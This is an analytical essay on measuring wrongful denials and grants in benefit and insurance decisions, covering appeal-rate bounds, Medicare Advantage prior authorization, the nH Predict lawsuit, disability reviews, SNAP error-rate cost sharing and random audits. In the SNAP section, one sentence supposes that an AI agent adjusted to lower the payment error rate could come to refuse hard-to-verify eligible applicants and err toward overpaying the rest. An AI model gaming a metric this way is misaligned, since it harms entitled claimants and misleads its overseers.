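Reviewers can be useful without being reliable. In the 100,000-claim example, the agent wrongly denies 3,500 entitled people. If reviewers catch only 30% of these errors instead of 80%, they still restore payments to 1,050 people, while their mistakes create 540 wrongful grants. Assuming the two errors are equally harmful and reviews cost nothing, reviewers do more good than harm when they catch more than about 15% of the wrongful denials. Michigan's fully automated fraud findings show the harm that can result when no one reviews decisions.

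This reply defends keeping the reviewers, but it doesn't justify adopting the system. If the agency approved the agent because it expected reviewers to catch 80% of wrongful denials, it expected 700 to remain. At 30%, 2,450 remain, and the agency might not have approved the agent had it known. Green is therefore right to ask for evidence before an agency relies on human review. The agency could collect some by adding test files with known errors to the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they correct. It should include errors that the agent presents confidently and with a plausible explanation, since reviewers are most likely to miss those.

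## What appeal and reversal rates can show

Few agencies plant test errors in their reviewers' files, but most know how many people appeal and how many of them win. The reversal rate covers only the refusals that somebody contested, though lawyers and journalists often treat it as an error rate. Together, the appeal and reversal rates put bounds on how many refusals could have been wrong. An agency can also find a defect by investigating a cluster of successful appeals.

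### Why appeals check only refusals

People who receive a wrongful grant have no reason to appeal, so appeals can correct only wrongful denials.

Under a rule that escalates only denials, staff have already reviewed the decisions that people can appeal. In the example of 100,000 claims, reviewing every denial leaves 700 wrongful denials and 3,540 wrongful grants. If half of the 700 wrongly denied claimants win on appeal, 3,890 errors remain, and 91% of them are wrongful grants.

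Partial approvals are an exception. If an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions, the patient can appeal about the other four.

### How much the two rates reveal

Call the appeal rate a and the reversal rate o, and assume for now that whoever hears the appeals always decides them correctly. Then a·o is the share of all refusals that people appealed and that were wrong. Nobody appealed the remaining 1 − a. If all of those refusals were right, the share of wrong refusals is just a·o. If all of them were wrong, it is a·o + (1 − a). So

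a·o ≤ share of refusals that were wrong ≤ a·o + (1 − a)

If a is the share of refusals that people appeal, the range of possible values for the share of wrong refusals has a width of 1 − a, whatever the reversal rate. An agency could narrow this range to ten percentage points only if people appealed nine in ten refusals.

In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

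| Denials in 2024 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 2.2% | 91,000 |
| Not appealed | 88.5% | 3,630,000 |

Between 9.3% and 97.8% of the denials were therefore wrong. The 80.7% reversal rate is within that range, but it is the true error rate only if the patients who did not appeal had cases as strong as those of the patients who did. Wrongful denials made up between 0.7% and 7.6% of all requests. Appeals cannot be used to estimate errors among the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full.

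### Why the 2025 figures are not comparable

Insurers seem to have become stricter in 2025 while losing fewer appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. But these figures come from only six large insurers, exclude urgent requests, and weight each insurer by membership.

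Weighting alone can change the result considerably. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal membership, pooling their requests would give a denial rate of about 6.4%, but weighting by members would give 8.5%. Weighting may also have lowered the average reversal rate in 2025, when Kaiser overturned only 40% of appealed denials, because that average weights Kaiser by its membership. Kaiser had little effect on the 2024 total because its members made few requests and appealed just 1.6% of denials.

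Some of the increase in denials may still be real, since UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests in 2025. But insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the 2025 range from these figures. If the appeal rate had stayed at 11.5%, the range would be 7.7% to 96.2%, almost as wide as before.

### What inspectors found in a random sample of refusals

Narrowing the range requires someone to review the refusals that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The inspectors drew a stratified random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Medicare Advantage Regulatory Scrutiny Keeps Pace with Growth* (2022). Of these, 247 were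 eligible, according to Arushi Pandya's summary on the legal site JD Supra. Coding experts read all the case files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them.

The inspectors concluded that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports that this projects to 1,631 of nearly 12,300 denials in the week. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 9% and 17%, if we treat the sample as a simple random one. That is still far narrower than the range that hundreds of thousands of appeals can provide.

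The sample also gives a rough idea of how many wrongly denied patients did not appeal. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won slightly more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 75 appeals and about 60 reversals. The inspectors' rate implies 130 wrongful denials. If all 60 reversals were among them, patients did not appeal the other 70, so appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrongful denials. (This combines a full year's figures for all insurers with one week's figures for 15 of them.)

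The 13% may be out of date. One common cause of the wrongful denials was that insurers applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules. Since 2024, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage insurers from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, so this kind of error should have become less common.

### Appeals about care after a hospital stay

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), published in June, gives newer figures on requests for nursing-facility care that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. It analyses denial and reversal rates but does not re-decide individual cases, so it cannot narrow the range as the 2022 sample did. A companion report covers inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*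 (2026) brings the figures together. The last column of the table applies the formula to these figures.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

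Nursing facilities have by far the highest reversal rate, which the inspector general took as a sign of problems in the first reviews. But the minimum share of denials that were wrong is only slightly higher than for the other two types of care, because fewer patients appealed. Insurers denied a far larger share of requests for long-term care hospitals. They denied and later overturned about 84 of every 1,000 of those requests, compared with about 21 for nursing facilities. An official who looked only at reversal rates would investigate nursing facilities and might miss long-term care hospitals, where insurers overturned the most denials per request.

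### Why reversal rates are higher than error rates

Selection explains some of the gap between the 13% error rate and the 80% reversal rate, but probably not all of it. A doctor who knows the coverage rules is more likely to appeal a refusal that breaks them than one that follows them. But if every reversal in 2019 corrected a wrongful denial, 60 of the 130 wrongly denied patients appealed, compared with 15 of the 870 whose denials were correct, which would make the wrongly denied patients about 27 times as likely to appeal. That difference is so large that insurers probably also reversed some denials that the inspectors would have considered correct.

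New evidence could account for some of those reversals. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If a hospital sends the therapist's notes only with the appeal, the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. The refusal was still a wrongful denial, because the patient was entitled to the care all along, but the remedy is for the insurer to ask for the notes before refusing. If half of the 2024 reversals depended on new documents, the share of denials known to be wrong on the original evidence falls from 9.3% to 4.6%. Disability appeals have the same problem, because claimants often submit new medical evidence.

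The 2022 inspection found that insurers had sometimes asked for more documents when the file already showed that the care was necessary, so missing documents do not explain every reversal.

The standard for deciding an appeal can also differ from the one inspectors use. Medicare Advantage insurers hear the first appeal of their own denials. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing at that stage harms the plan's published quality rating. An insurer may therefore concede an appeal even if it still thinks the denial was right. This may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, while insurers in two other markets, which lack automatic independent review, overturned 47% and 43%. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% in one of those markets, Medicaid managed care, so automatic review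 cannot be the only cause of high reversal rates.

Cost may have the opposite effect. An average stay costs traditional Medicare $16,000 in a nursing facility, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, and insurers conceded less often as the cost rose. Fewer patients may have needed the most expensive care, but insurers may also have been less willing to admit a mistake when doing so would cost more. In that case, some of the upheld denials were wrong too. The formula's assumption that appeals are always decided correctly can therefore fail in both directions.

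### The claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate

The best-known use of a reversal rate as an error rate comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off nursing care for older patients, knowing that the tool had a "90% error rate". The tool, developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care a patient should need by comparing the patient with six million others in a database.

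The plaintiffs based the figure on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but took that number from a study of the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which are separate from Medicare Advantage. Under the formula, those two rates would put the share of denials that were wrong between 0.18% and 99.98%.

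According to the inspector general's June 2026 report, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at the overall rate of 18%, between 17% and 99% of its denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

Even if 90% of naviHealth's denials were wrong, that rate would apply only to its denials, not to all its decisions. It denied 14% of the nursing-facility requests it handled, so wrongful denials could not exceed 14% of those decisions. These figures are for admissions, while much of the lawsuit is about ending coverage during a stay.

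The high reversal rate is not unique to naviHealth either. The company handled half of the requests and issued roughly 58% of the denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as other denials, an overall reversal rate of 95% implies a rate of about 92% for the others. Something common to nursing-facility denials, such as missing documents or insurers' willingness to concede, probably explains much of the rate.

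Appeals are also a weak measure of errors because they can be decided wrongly. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after about 19 days. His family appealed and lost, and according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, they paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, but a calculation that assumes appeals are decided correctly would count his denial as correct.

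To measure the tool's accuracy, independent clinicians would have to assess how much care a random sample of patients needed and compare their assessments with the tool's predictions. Comparing predictions with actual stays would not be enough. The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, actual stays would match the predictions even when patients needed longer.

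UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations and argues that the 90% claim appears to rest on data about the whole Medicare Advantage market. The company denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

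The lawsuit is still at an early stage, although posts presenting it as breaking news spread again in September 2026. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found that federal Medicare law overrides most of the claims, but it allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of AI (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

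A trial might not establish the tool's error rate. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). A court could decide whether the company kept that promise without determining how often the tool was wrong. The plaintiffs also propose to measure damages by how much members overpaid for their plans (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026), which would not require counting wrongful denials.

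### Who does not appeal

People who don't appeal may still think the decision was wrong. In Michigan, most of the unappealed fraud findings that the agency later re-examined were wrong. The patients in the UnitedHealth lawsuit were old and often seriously ill, and had to choose between leaving care and paying for it themselves while they appealed. *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that when patients won, the company immediately requested new medical records to restart the process. UnitedHealth denies this, but a patient who expects another refusal has less reason to appeal the first one.

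The UK's system for reviewing immigration refusals also gives people reasons not to use it. In 2014 Parliament replaced many rights of appeal to a judge with "administrative review", in which the Home Office checks its own decision for mistakes. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that most applicants pay £80, which they get back if the Home Office withdraws the refusal, and that they have 28 days to apply from abroad and usually 14 from within the UK. The Home Office originally aimed to answer within 28 days, but the government now warns on its website that a result can take 12 months or more.

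Someone who needs a visa to start a job next month gains little from having a refusal overturned in a year. She may apply again instead, but if she has already asked for a review, the new application automatically withdraws that request. The review statistics then contain no ruling on whether the refusal was wrong, even if the new application succeeds.

The inspectors heard a suggestion that the share of reviews overturning a decision indicates how good the original decisions were. According to the report's foreword, the previous chief inspector, David Bolt, accepted this only if the reviews were reliable and dissatisfied applicants saw them as an efficient and effective remedy. If reviews are unreliable, a reversal does not establish that the first decision was wrong. If applicants see no point in asking for a review, few will ask, and the rate will cover only their cases.

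Obstacles to appealing can also change the reversal rate even when decisions stay the same. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applications a month, receives 200 appeals and loses 80 of them, a reversal rate of 40%. It then introduces an appeal fee that deters mainly people with weak cases, so it receives 100 appeals and loses 60. The reversal rate rises to 60% and the number of successful appeals falls from 80 to 60, although the quality of the original decisions has not changed.

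### Using appeals to find defects

Even a low appeal rate can help an agency discover a systematic error. If n people receive wrongful refusals for the same reason and each has a chance a of appealing, the chance of at least one appeal is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At Medicare Advantage's appeal rate of 11.5%, 25 wrongful refusals are enough for a 95% chance of at least one appeal. At the 0.2% rate alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, it would take about 1,500. The calculation assumes that people decide independently and are equally likely to appeal, so it overstates the chance of an appeal when a defect mainly affects people who never receive their refusal letters.

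A successful appeal exposes a defect in the agent only if the agency looks for the cause of the error. A caseworker who restores a benefit after finding that the agent mistook fortnightly pay for weekly pay has corrected one decision. The agency still needs to search for every other claim with fortnightly pay, including those that nobody appealed. To allow such searches, it should record the reason for each refusal, the rule and data source used, and the version of the agent that made the decision.

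These records also make sudden changes easier to interpret. Suppose successful appeals against refusals for excess income rise from 3 to 25 a month after a software update, while successful appeals on other grounds stay the same. A new fee or a publicity campaign would probably have affected every kind of refusal, so the update is the more likely cause. The agency still needs to review a sample of the income refusals to confirm the defect and find out how many people it affected.

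Medicare's current records don't separate types of care because insurers report only totals for each contract, so KFF's annual figures could not have shown the 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities. The inspector general had to collect separate data to find it, and also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing-facility requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Medicare could use that difference to choose which files to examine, including denials that nobody appealed.

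The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the three recommendations in the nursing-facility report. It is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Better data will help only if CMS acts on it. Australia's government, for example, kept using income averaging despite hundreds of tribunal rulings against it.

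## Official error counts that favour one direction

An agency can favour one direction through the errors it counts, even when people make every decision. In two large US programmes, disability benefits and SNAP food assistance, caseworkers decide claims, but federal law attaches more checks or more money to mistakes in paying benefits than to mistakes in refusing them.

### Social Security's check on disability grants

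State offices decide whether applicants for federal disability benefits meet the medical rules. The Social Security Administration must review at least half of the states' approvals before paying benefits. This requirement covers disability insurance, which workers earn by paying payroll taxes, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) for disabled adults with little money. The agency uses a predictive model to identify the approvals most likely to be wrong and samples from those, as its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) explains.

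The latest figures, for fiscal year 2024, come from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*.

| | Disability insurance | Adult SSI only |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by state offices | 519,615 | 171,558 |
| Reviewed before payment | 265,611 (51.1%) | 88,885 (51.8%) |
| Returned to the state for correction | 11,656 (4.4%) | 2,960 (3.3%) |
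| Expected to become denials | 4,652 (1.8%) | 1,055 (1.2%) |
| Expected to remain denials after appeals | 2,477 (0.9%) | 666 (0.7%) |

(Percentages below the second row are shares of the grants reviewed. The first column includes people who claimed both benefits.) The rates had barely changed since 2023, when reviewers returned 3.5% of adult SSI grants, according to the Social Security Administration. The model selects doubtful cases for review, so the unreviewed grants probably contained a smaller share of errors.

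The reviews cost about $74 million including appeals, or roughly $207 each. Very few change the outcome, but the agency expects them to save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $290,000 for each person who remains denied. The return is about $14 per dollar spent for disability insurance and $3 for adult SSI, where benefits are smaller.

The last two rows of the table are less reassuring, because reviewers turn an estimated 5,707 grants into denials and the agency expects 45% of those people to win their benefits back on appeal. Some will have become sicker or found new evidence by then. Others were presumably entitled all along, and the review only delayed their benefits. The agency excludes people who win from its savings but includes anyone who was entitled and gave up.

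### How the agency samples denials

Federal law sets no similar minimum for reviewing denials before they take effect. The agency includes denials in the general quality checks that measure each state's accuracy. It can also run targeted denial reviews, using a model to find denials likely to contain mistakes. These reviews are discretionary, and their findings do not count against a state's accuracy, although the state must correct any mistakes.

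The agency's method of calculating savings also makes it hard to justify reviewing more denials. When a review corrects a wrongful grant, the agency counts the benefits it no longer pays as a saving. Correcting a wrongful denial would count as a loss, because the agency then has to pay benefits. If we instead valued a wrongful denial at the $290,000 the claimant loses, a $207 review would be worthwhile even if it corrected only one denial in 1,400. This overstates the review's value, because many wrongly denied claimants eventually win on appeal without it. But even if nine in ten of them did, and we ignored the harm of waiting, correcting one denial in 140 would be enough.

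### Why appeal results are not the missing error rate

A refused claimant can ask the state office to reconsider, and then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Social Security Administration but decides cases independently. In recent years state offices have granted roughly 15% of the claims they reconsidered, and judges about half of those that reached a hearing. Refusals may be far less reliable than grants, but comparing these figures with the 1.2% of reviewed SSI grants that become denials cannot establish that.

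One reason is that a model selects which grants to review, while claimants decide whether to appeal. As with Medicare appeals, we can therefore learn little from the results about the people who gave up. The evidence also differs. A federal reviewer checks whether the file supports the state's decision soon after the state makes it. A judge decides the case afresh, and may do so a year or more later, with new medical records and the claimant in the room.

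Decisions also depend on the standard applied. For a 1982 report to Congress, the agency had reviewers re-decide a sample of hearing cases in which judges had granted 64% of the claims. Reviewers who applied the judges' standards would have granted 48%, while those who applied the state offices' standards would have granted only 13%. Much of the difference between state offices and judges therefore came from the rules each applied, so a high reversal rate at hearings does not mean that state examiners were careless.

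### The Bellmon review of generous judges

That report came out of a one-sided review programme. In 1980 Congress had passed a provision, named after Senator Henry Bellmon, requiring the agency to start reviewing judges' decisions on its own initiative. The agency concentrated on grants, although the provision did not single them out. It chose individual judges for closer review because they granted benefits unusually often, but gave no equivalent scrutiny to judges who refused them unusually often.

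Claimants do not appeal wrongful grants, which gave the agency a reasonable argument for checking grants but not for choosing judges by how often they grant. A judge with a high grant rate may be too lenient or may have stronger cases. The agency could have found mistakes by reviewing a random sample of every judge's grants, without suggesting to judges that they could avoid scrutiny by granting fewer claims.

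The judges' association sued. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court in Washington concluded that the focus on grant rates had created an atmosphere of tension and unfairness that violated the spirit of the law on administrative hearings. The court did not order the agency to stop selecting individual judges by their grant rates, because the agency had already dropped the practice.

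It is less clear whether the review changed decisions. The court found no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but thought it might have affected some close cases, especially those that depended on subjective symptoms such as pain. This is plausible, but the court inferred it rather than measured it. Even a fall in the selected judges' grant rates would have been weak evidence of an effect, because judges chosen for an unusually high rate in one year tend to be closer to average the next anyway.

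### SNAP's two error rates

In SNAP, the federal government measures both directions but charges states for only one. The payment error rate covers households that received benefits. For each household in a random sample, auditors compare what the state paid with what it should have paid, and then

payment error rate = total overpayments and underpayments ÷ total benefits paid

The calculation ignores errors of up to $58 a month (in fiscal year 2026) if the household was eligible. The national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 represents $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). The calculation excludes households that the state wrongly refused, because they received nothing.

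The case and procedural error rate is a separate measure for refusals, covering households whose benefits the state denied, stopped or suspended. In fiscal year 2024 the national rate was 43.81%, and state rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). USDA's June 2026 press release announcing the 2025 payment error rates did not mention refusals.

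The 43.81% error rate for refusals includes late actions, skipped procedures and faulty letters as well as wrong decisions. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a breakdown for fiscal year 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5%. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases. States sent an inaccurate notice in 18%, an unclear one in 15% and none in 7%. A family that gets no letter may lose its chance to appeal, so these mistakes matter, but many of the families affected were probably ineligible.

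FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, makes this mistake when it writes that in 14 states more than half of eligible applicants and participants were wrongfully denied or cut off. It also calls the 43.81% four times as high as the payment error rate, although the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of dollars.

FRAC's stronger argument is about what the rate omits. If an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper denial for not completing it. The rate can therefore overstate wrongful denials because it counts bad letters. It can also understate them because it treats denials caused by the state's own phone queue as proper, and even the 17% is only an approximation.

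### Charging states for payment errors alone

A law passed in July 2025 ties each state's share of SNAP benefit costs to its payment error rate, starting in October 2027, when fiscal year 2028 begins. A state will pay nothing if its rate is below 6%, 5% of its benefit costs if the rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. Errors in refusals do not affect what a state owes.

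For 2028, a state can use its error rate from either 2025 or 2026. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. States with rates above about 13.3% in 2025 or 2026 get a temporary exemption, which ends by 2030. Brookings calculates that 35 states would owe something in 2028 based on their 2025 rates.

| State | Case and procedural error rate, 2024 | Payment error rate, 2025 | Share owed in 2028 on the 2025 rate |
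|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 7.1% | 2.5% | None |
| Utah | 67.2% | 5.5% | None |
| Massachusetts | 21.1% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Georgia | 82.3% | 15.2% | None (exempt) |

Utah would owe nothing and Massachusetts would owe 15%, although Utah's error rate for refusals was three times that of Massachusetts. South Dakota had low error rates in both columns, so a state can pay accurately without mishandling refusals.

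Fifteen per cent of California's benefits in 2025 would be $1.9 billion. California's payment error rate was 10.93%, and falling just below 10% would cut its bill by about $630 million. Because auditors estimate the rate from a sample, chance could decide whether a state falls above or below 10%. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, found that states' shares will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone.

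USDA still requires a corrective plan from states whose error rate for refusals is above the national average. It also used to pay bonuses for good performance, including on refusals, but Congress abolished them in 2018.

### Whether refusing doubtful cases lowers the bill

Advocates for recipients predict that states will refuse some people rather than risk paying them the wrong amount (Fortune, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a think tank that opposes the cost shift, says some states have already made it harder for eligible families to get SNAP, partly to reduce errors.

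The main counterargument comes from Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. Corinth points out that enrolling a household raises the total benefits paid as well as the possible errors. It lowers the state's payment error rate if

expected error ÷ household's benefit < the state's current payment error rate

A state therefore has a reason to enroll households whose circumstances are easy to verify, especially those due large benefits.

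Suppose a state pays $1 billion a year in benefits with $100 million in errors, a rate of 10%. It owes 15% of the total, or $150 million. Pensioners with steady incomes receive $100 million, with $3 million in errors. If the state dropped them, its error rate would rise to 10.8%. Workers with irregular hours also receive $100 million, but with $25 million in errors. All of these workers are eligible, and the errors are only in the amounts. If the state dropped them, its error rate would fall to 8.3% and it would owe 10% of $900 million, or $90 million. Refusing these eligible workers would therefore reduce what the state owes by $60 million.

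Corinth's formula therefore refutes the claim that states gain from refusing everyone, but it also identifies who is at risk. Eligible people with irregular pay or changing households are the hardest to verify, and Corinth acknowledges that a state might refuse them if the expected error is large enough. Once a state owes a share, it also saves money on every household it drops. Dropping the pensioners would reduce the state's bill from $150 million to $135 million despite the higher error rate. (The federal government would still pay at least 85% of benefits, so it is unclear how much this matters to states.)

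For households that do get benefits, the formula favours overpayment. If a family is due $300, an overpayment of $100 is 25% of the $400 paid, while an underpayment of $100 is 50% of the $200 paid. In a large state, an overpayment of d dollars raises the error rate roughly in proportion to d × (1 − R), where R is the current rate, and an underpayment raises it roughly in proportion to d × (1 + R). At a rate of 10%, underpaying by $100 raises the rate about as much as overpaying by $122. Overpaying an eligible household by up to $58 lowers the rate slightly, because the extra money increases total benefits without counting as an error.

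A state trying to minimise the rate would therefore refuse the most doubtful applicants and err towards generosity with the rest. An AI agent adjusted to lower the rate could come to do the same. Corinth suggests dividing by the benefits households should have received instead of those they did receive. That would remove the bias towards overpayment, but the rate would still omit refused households.

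### What has happened so far

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. The 2025 law also expanded work requirements and excluded some refugees, so the fall alone is not evidence that states are refusing doubtful cases.

To separate the causes, Corinth used 2024 payment error rates to compare states with different incentives. The 33 states between 6% and 13.33% had the most to gain from reducing errors quickly. Their caseloads fell by 10.3% on average, or 9.0% without Arizona. Caseloads fell by 7.0% in the eight states below 6%, and by 7.2% in the ten jurisdictions above 13.33%, which might get an exemption. The differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when Corinth gave larger states more weight.

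This is the best test so far, and it counts against the idea that the strength of the incentive explains which states lost the most recipients. But as Corinth notes, it cannot detect a response common to all states. Such a response is plausible because every state's 2027 error rate will determine what it owes in 2030. Even exempt states therefore had reason to prepare. The study also measured caseloads rather than wrongful refusals, and a state could refuse more eligible workers and enroll more pensioners without its caseload changing much.

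Some states seem to respond to the formula. In *States Are Gaming SNAP Error Rates to Avoid Federal Penalties*, Boccia and Turman (2026) describe how New Mexico slowed its efforts to reduce payment errors because falling below the exemption threshold too soon could cost it up to $153 million. An official called this a "balancing act". Boccia and Turman, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, support cost sharing and want Congress to end the exemption. Their example shows that officials are willing to manage the error rate for money, although in this case that meant keeping errors high rather than refusing people.

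Arizona is the strongest case for the advocates' prediction. Its caseload fell by half in ten months, and in a statement published by ABC15, the state agency attributed some of the closures to its work on the payment error rate. The state now demands more documents and checks incomes more often. It also requires phone interviews, and former recipients told KJZZ (2026) that they were still eligible but could not get through. ProPublica interviewed Charisma Garcia, an unemployed mother of two, who spent weeks calling and then queued before sunrise at an office, where she learned that it was not doing interviews in person.

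If Arizona refuses someone like Garcia for missing the interview, the refusal will not count as a mistake in either error rate. But the cost-sharing rule is only one possible reason she could not get through. A commentary from the Cato Institute says the number of employees reviewing applications fell from 1,370 to 880 in the year to July 2025, partly because a federal grant ran out. That staff shortage might have caused long phone queues even without the rule.

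Arizona's payment error rate rose from 8.8% in 2024 to 10.8% in 2025, but this does not show that the new checks failed, because the 2025 fiscal year ended in September, before most of the drop in caseload. APHSA (2026), which represents state agencies, says the 2025 results mostly reflect how states worked before the new law. The official 2026 rates are due next summer. If Arizona's rate has fallen, someone will still have to check the refusals to find out whether the state became more accurate or just stopped paying the people it found hardest to assess.

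Other states are also tightening their rules. Legislators in 35 states introduced roughly 100 bills in 2026 in response to the federal changes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). At least seven states passed laws requiring US citizens who apply to provide more proof of citizenship. The think tank argues that many of the bills would make it harder for eligible people to get benefits, often without evidence that they would reduce payment errors.

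AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026) defends the charge. Payment errors averaged 6.6% before the pandemic, well below the current rate, and AEI argues that states should fix their operations instead of asking for a delay. That is a good reason to charge states for payment errors, but not a reason to exempt wrongful refusals. USDA already measures how often decisions to refuse are inaccurate, so Congress could include that rate in the charge and leave out errors in letters and procedures. Congress would first have to stop states from recording a refusal as correct when the applicant could not get an interview.

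On 6 December 2026, leaders of the agriculture committees in both houses of Congress released a draft farm bill that would postpone cost sharing until fiscal year 2030 (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar said the delay would give states two years to reduce their error rates, while the conservative House Freedom Caucus called it unacceptable (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026). The draft is not yet law.

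## Auditing the decisions that nobody escalates

The US government can publish an error rate for SNAP payments because auditors recalculate a random sample of them, including payments that nobody had questioned. If an agency's escalation rule lets an AI agent grant claims without human review, the same kind of random audit is the most direct way to find out how many of those grants are wrong.

### From the draw to the cause of an error

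The agency lists every decision that took effect, and a computer selects from the list at random. Every decision needs some chance of selection, and the agency has to record that chance. If a manager chooses the files, or an office leaves out the ones it cannot find, the sample no longer represents the whole list.

The auditor receives the application and the evidence, but not the agent's decision, its reasons or the letter. To avoid automation bias, she should decide the claim from scratch, calling the employer or asking the claimant for documents if necessary. A colleague then compares the two results, including the amount and the start date, because a claimant can be entitled to a benefit and still receive too little. If the results differ, a second auditor settles the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. The second auditor should also get some cases where the results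 matched, since the agent and the first auditor may have made the same mistake.

The audit must then establish why each error happened. A finding of "wrong income" is too vague, because the claimant may have misreported it, the agent may have misread a payslip, or the rule for calculating it may be wrong. Once the agency knows the cause, it can search for every other grant with the same feature. Auditors should also judge decisions against the law, not just the system's own rules, which were the main focus of VA's checklist for automated claims.

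### How many decisions to audit

If a share r of grants is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen grants are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2%, that chance falls just below 5% at 149 grants, so an audit of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

| Aim | Formula | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one error, with a 95% chance | n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r) | r = 2% | 149 cases |
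| Limit the error rate after finding no errors | r is below about 3 ÷ n | n = 300 | Below about 1% |
| Estimate the error rate to within a margin m | n = 1.96² · r · (1 − r) ÷ m² | r = 4.3%, m = 1 percentage point | About 1,590 cases |

(The last two rows use 95% confidence. The 4.3% is the share of wrongful grants in the example of 100,000 claims, 3,000 out of 69,500.)

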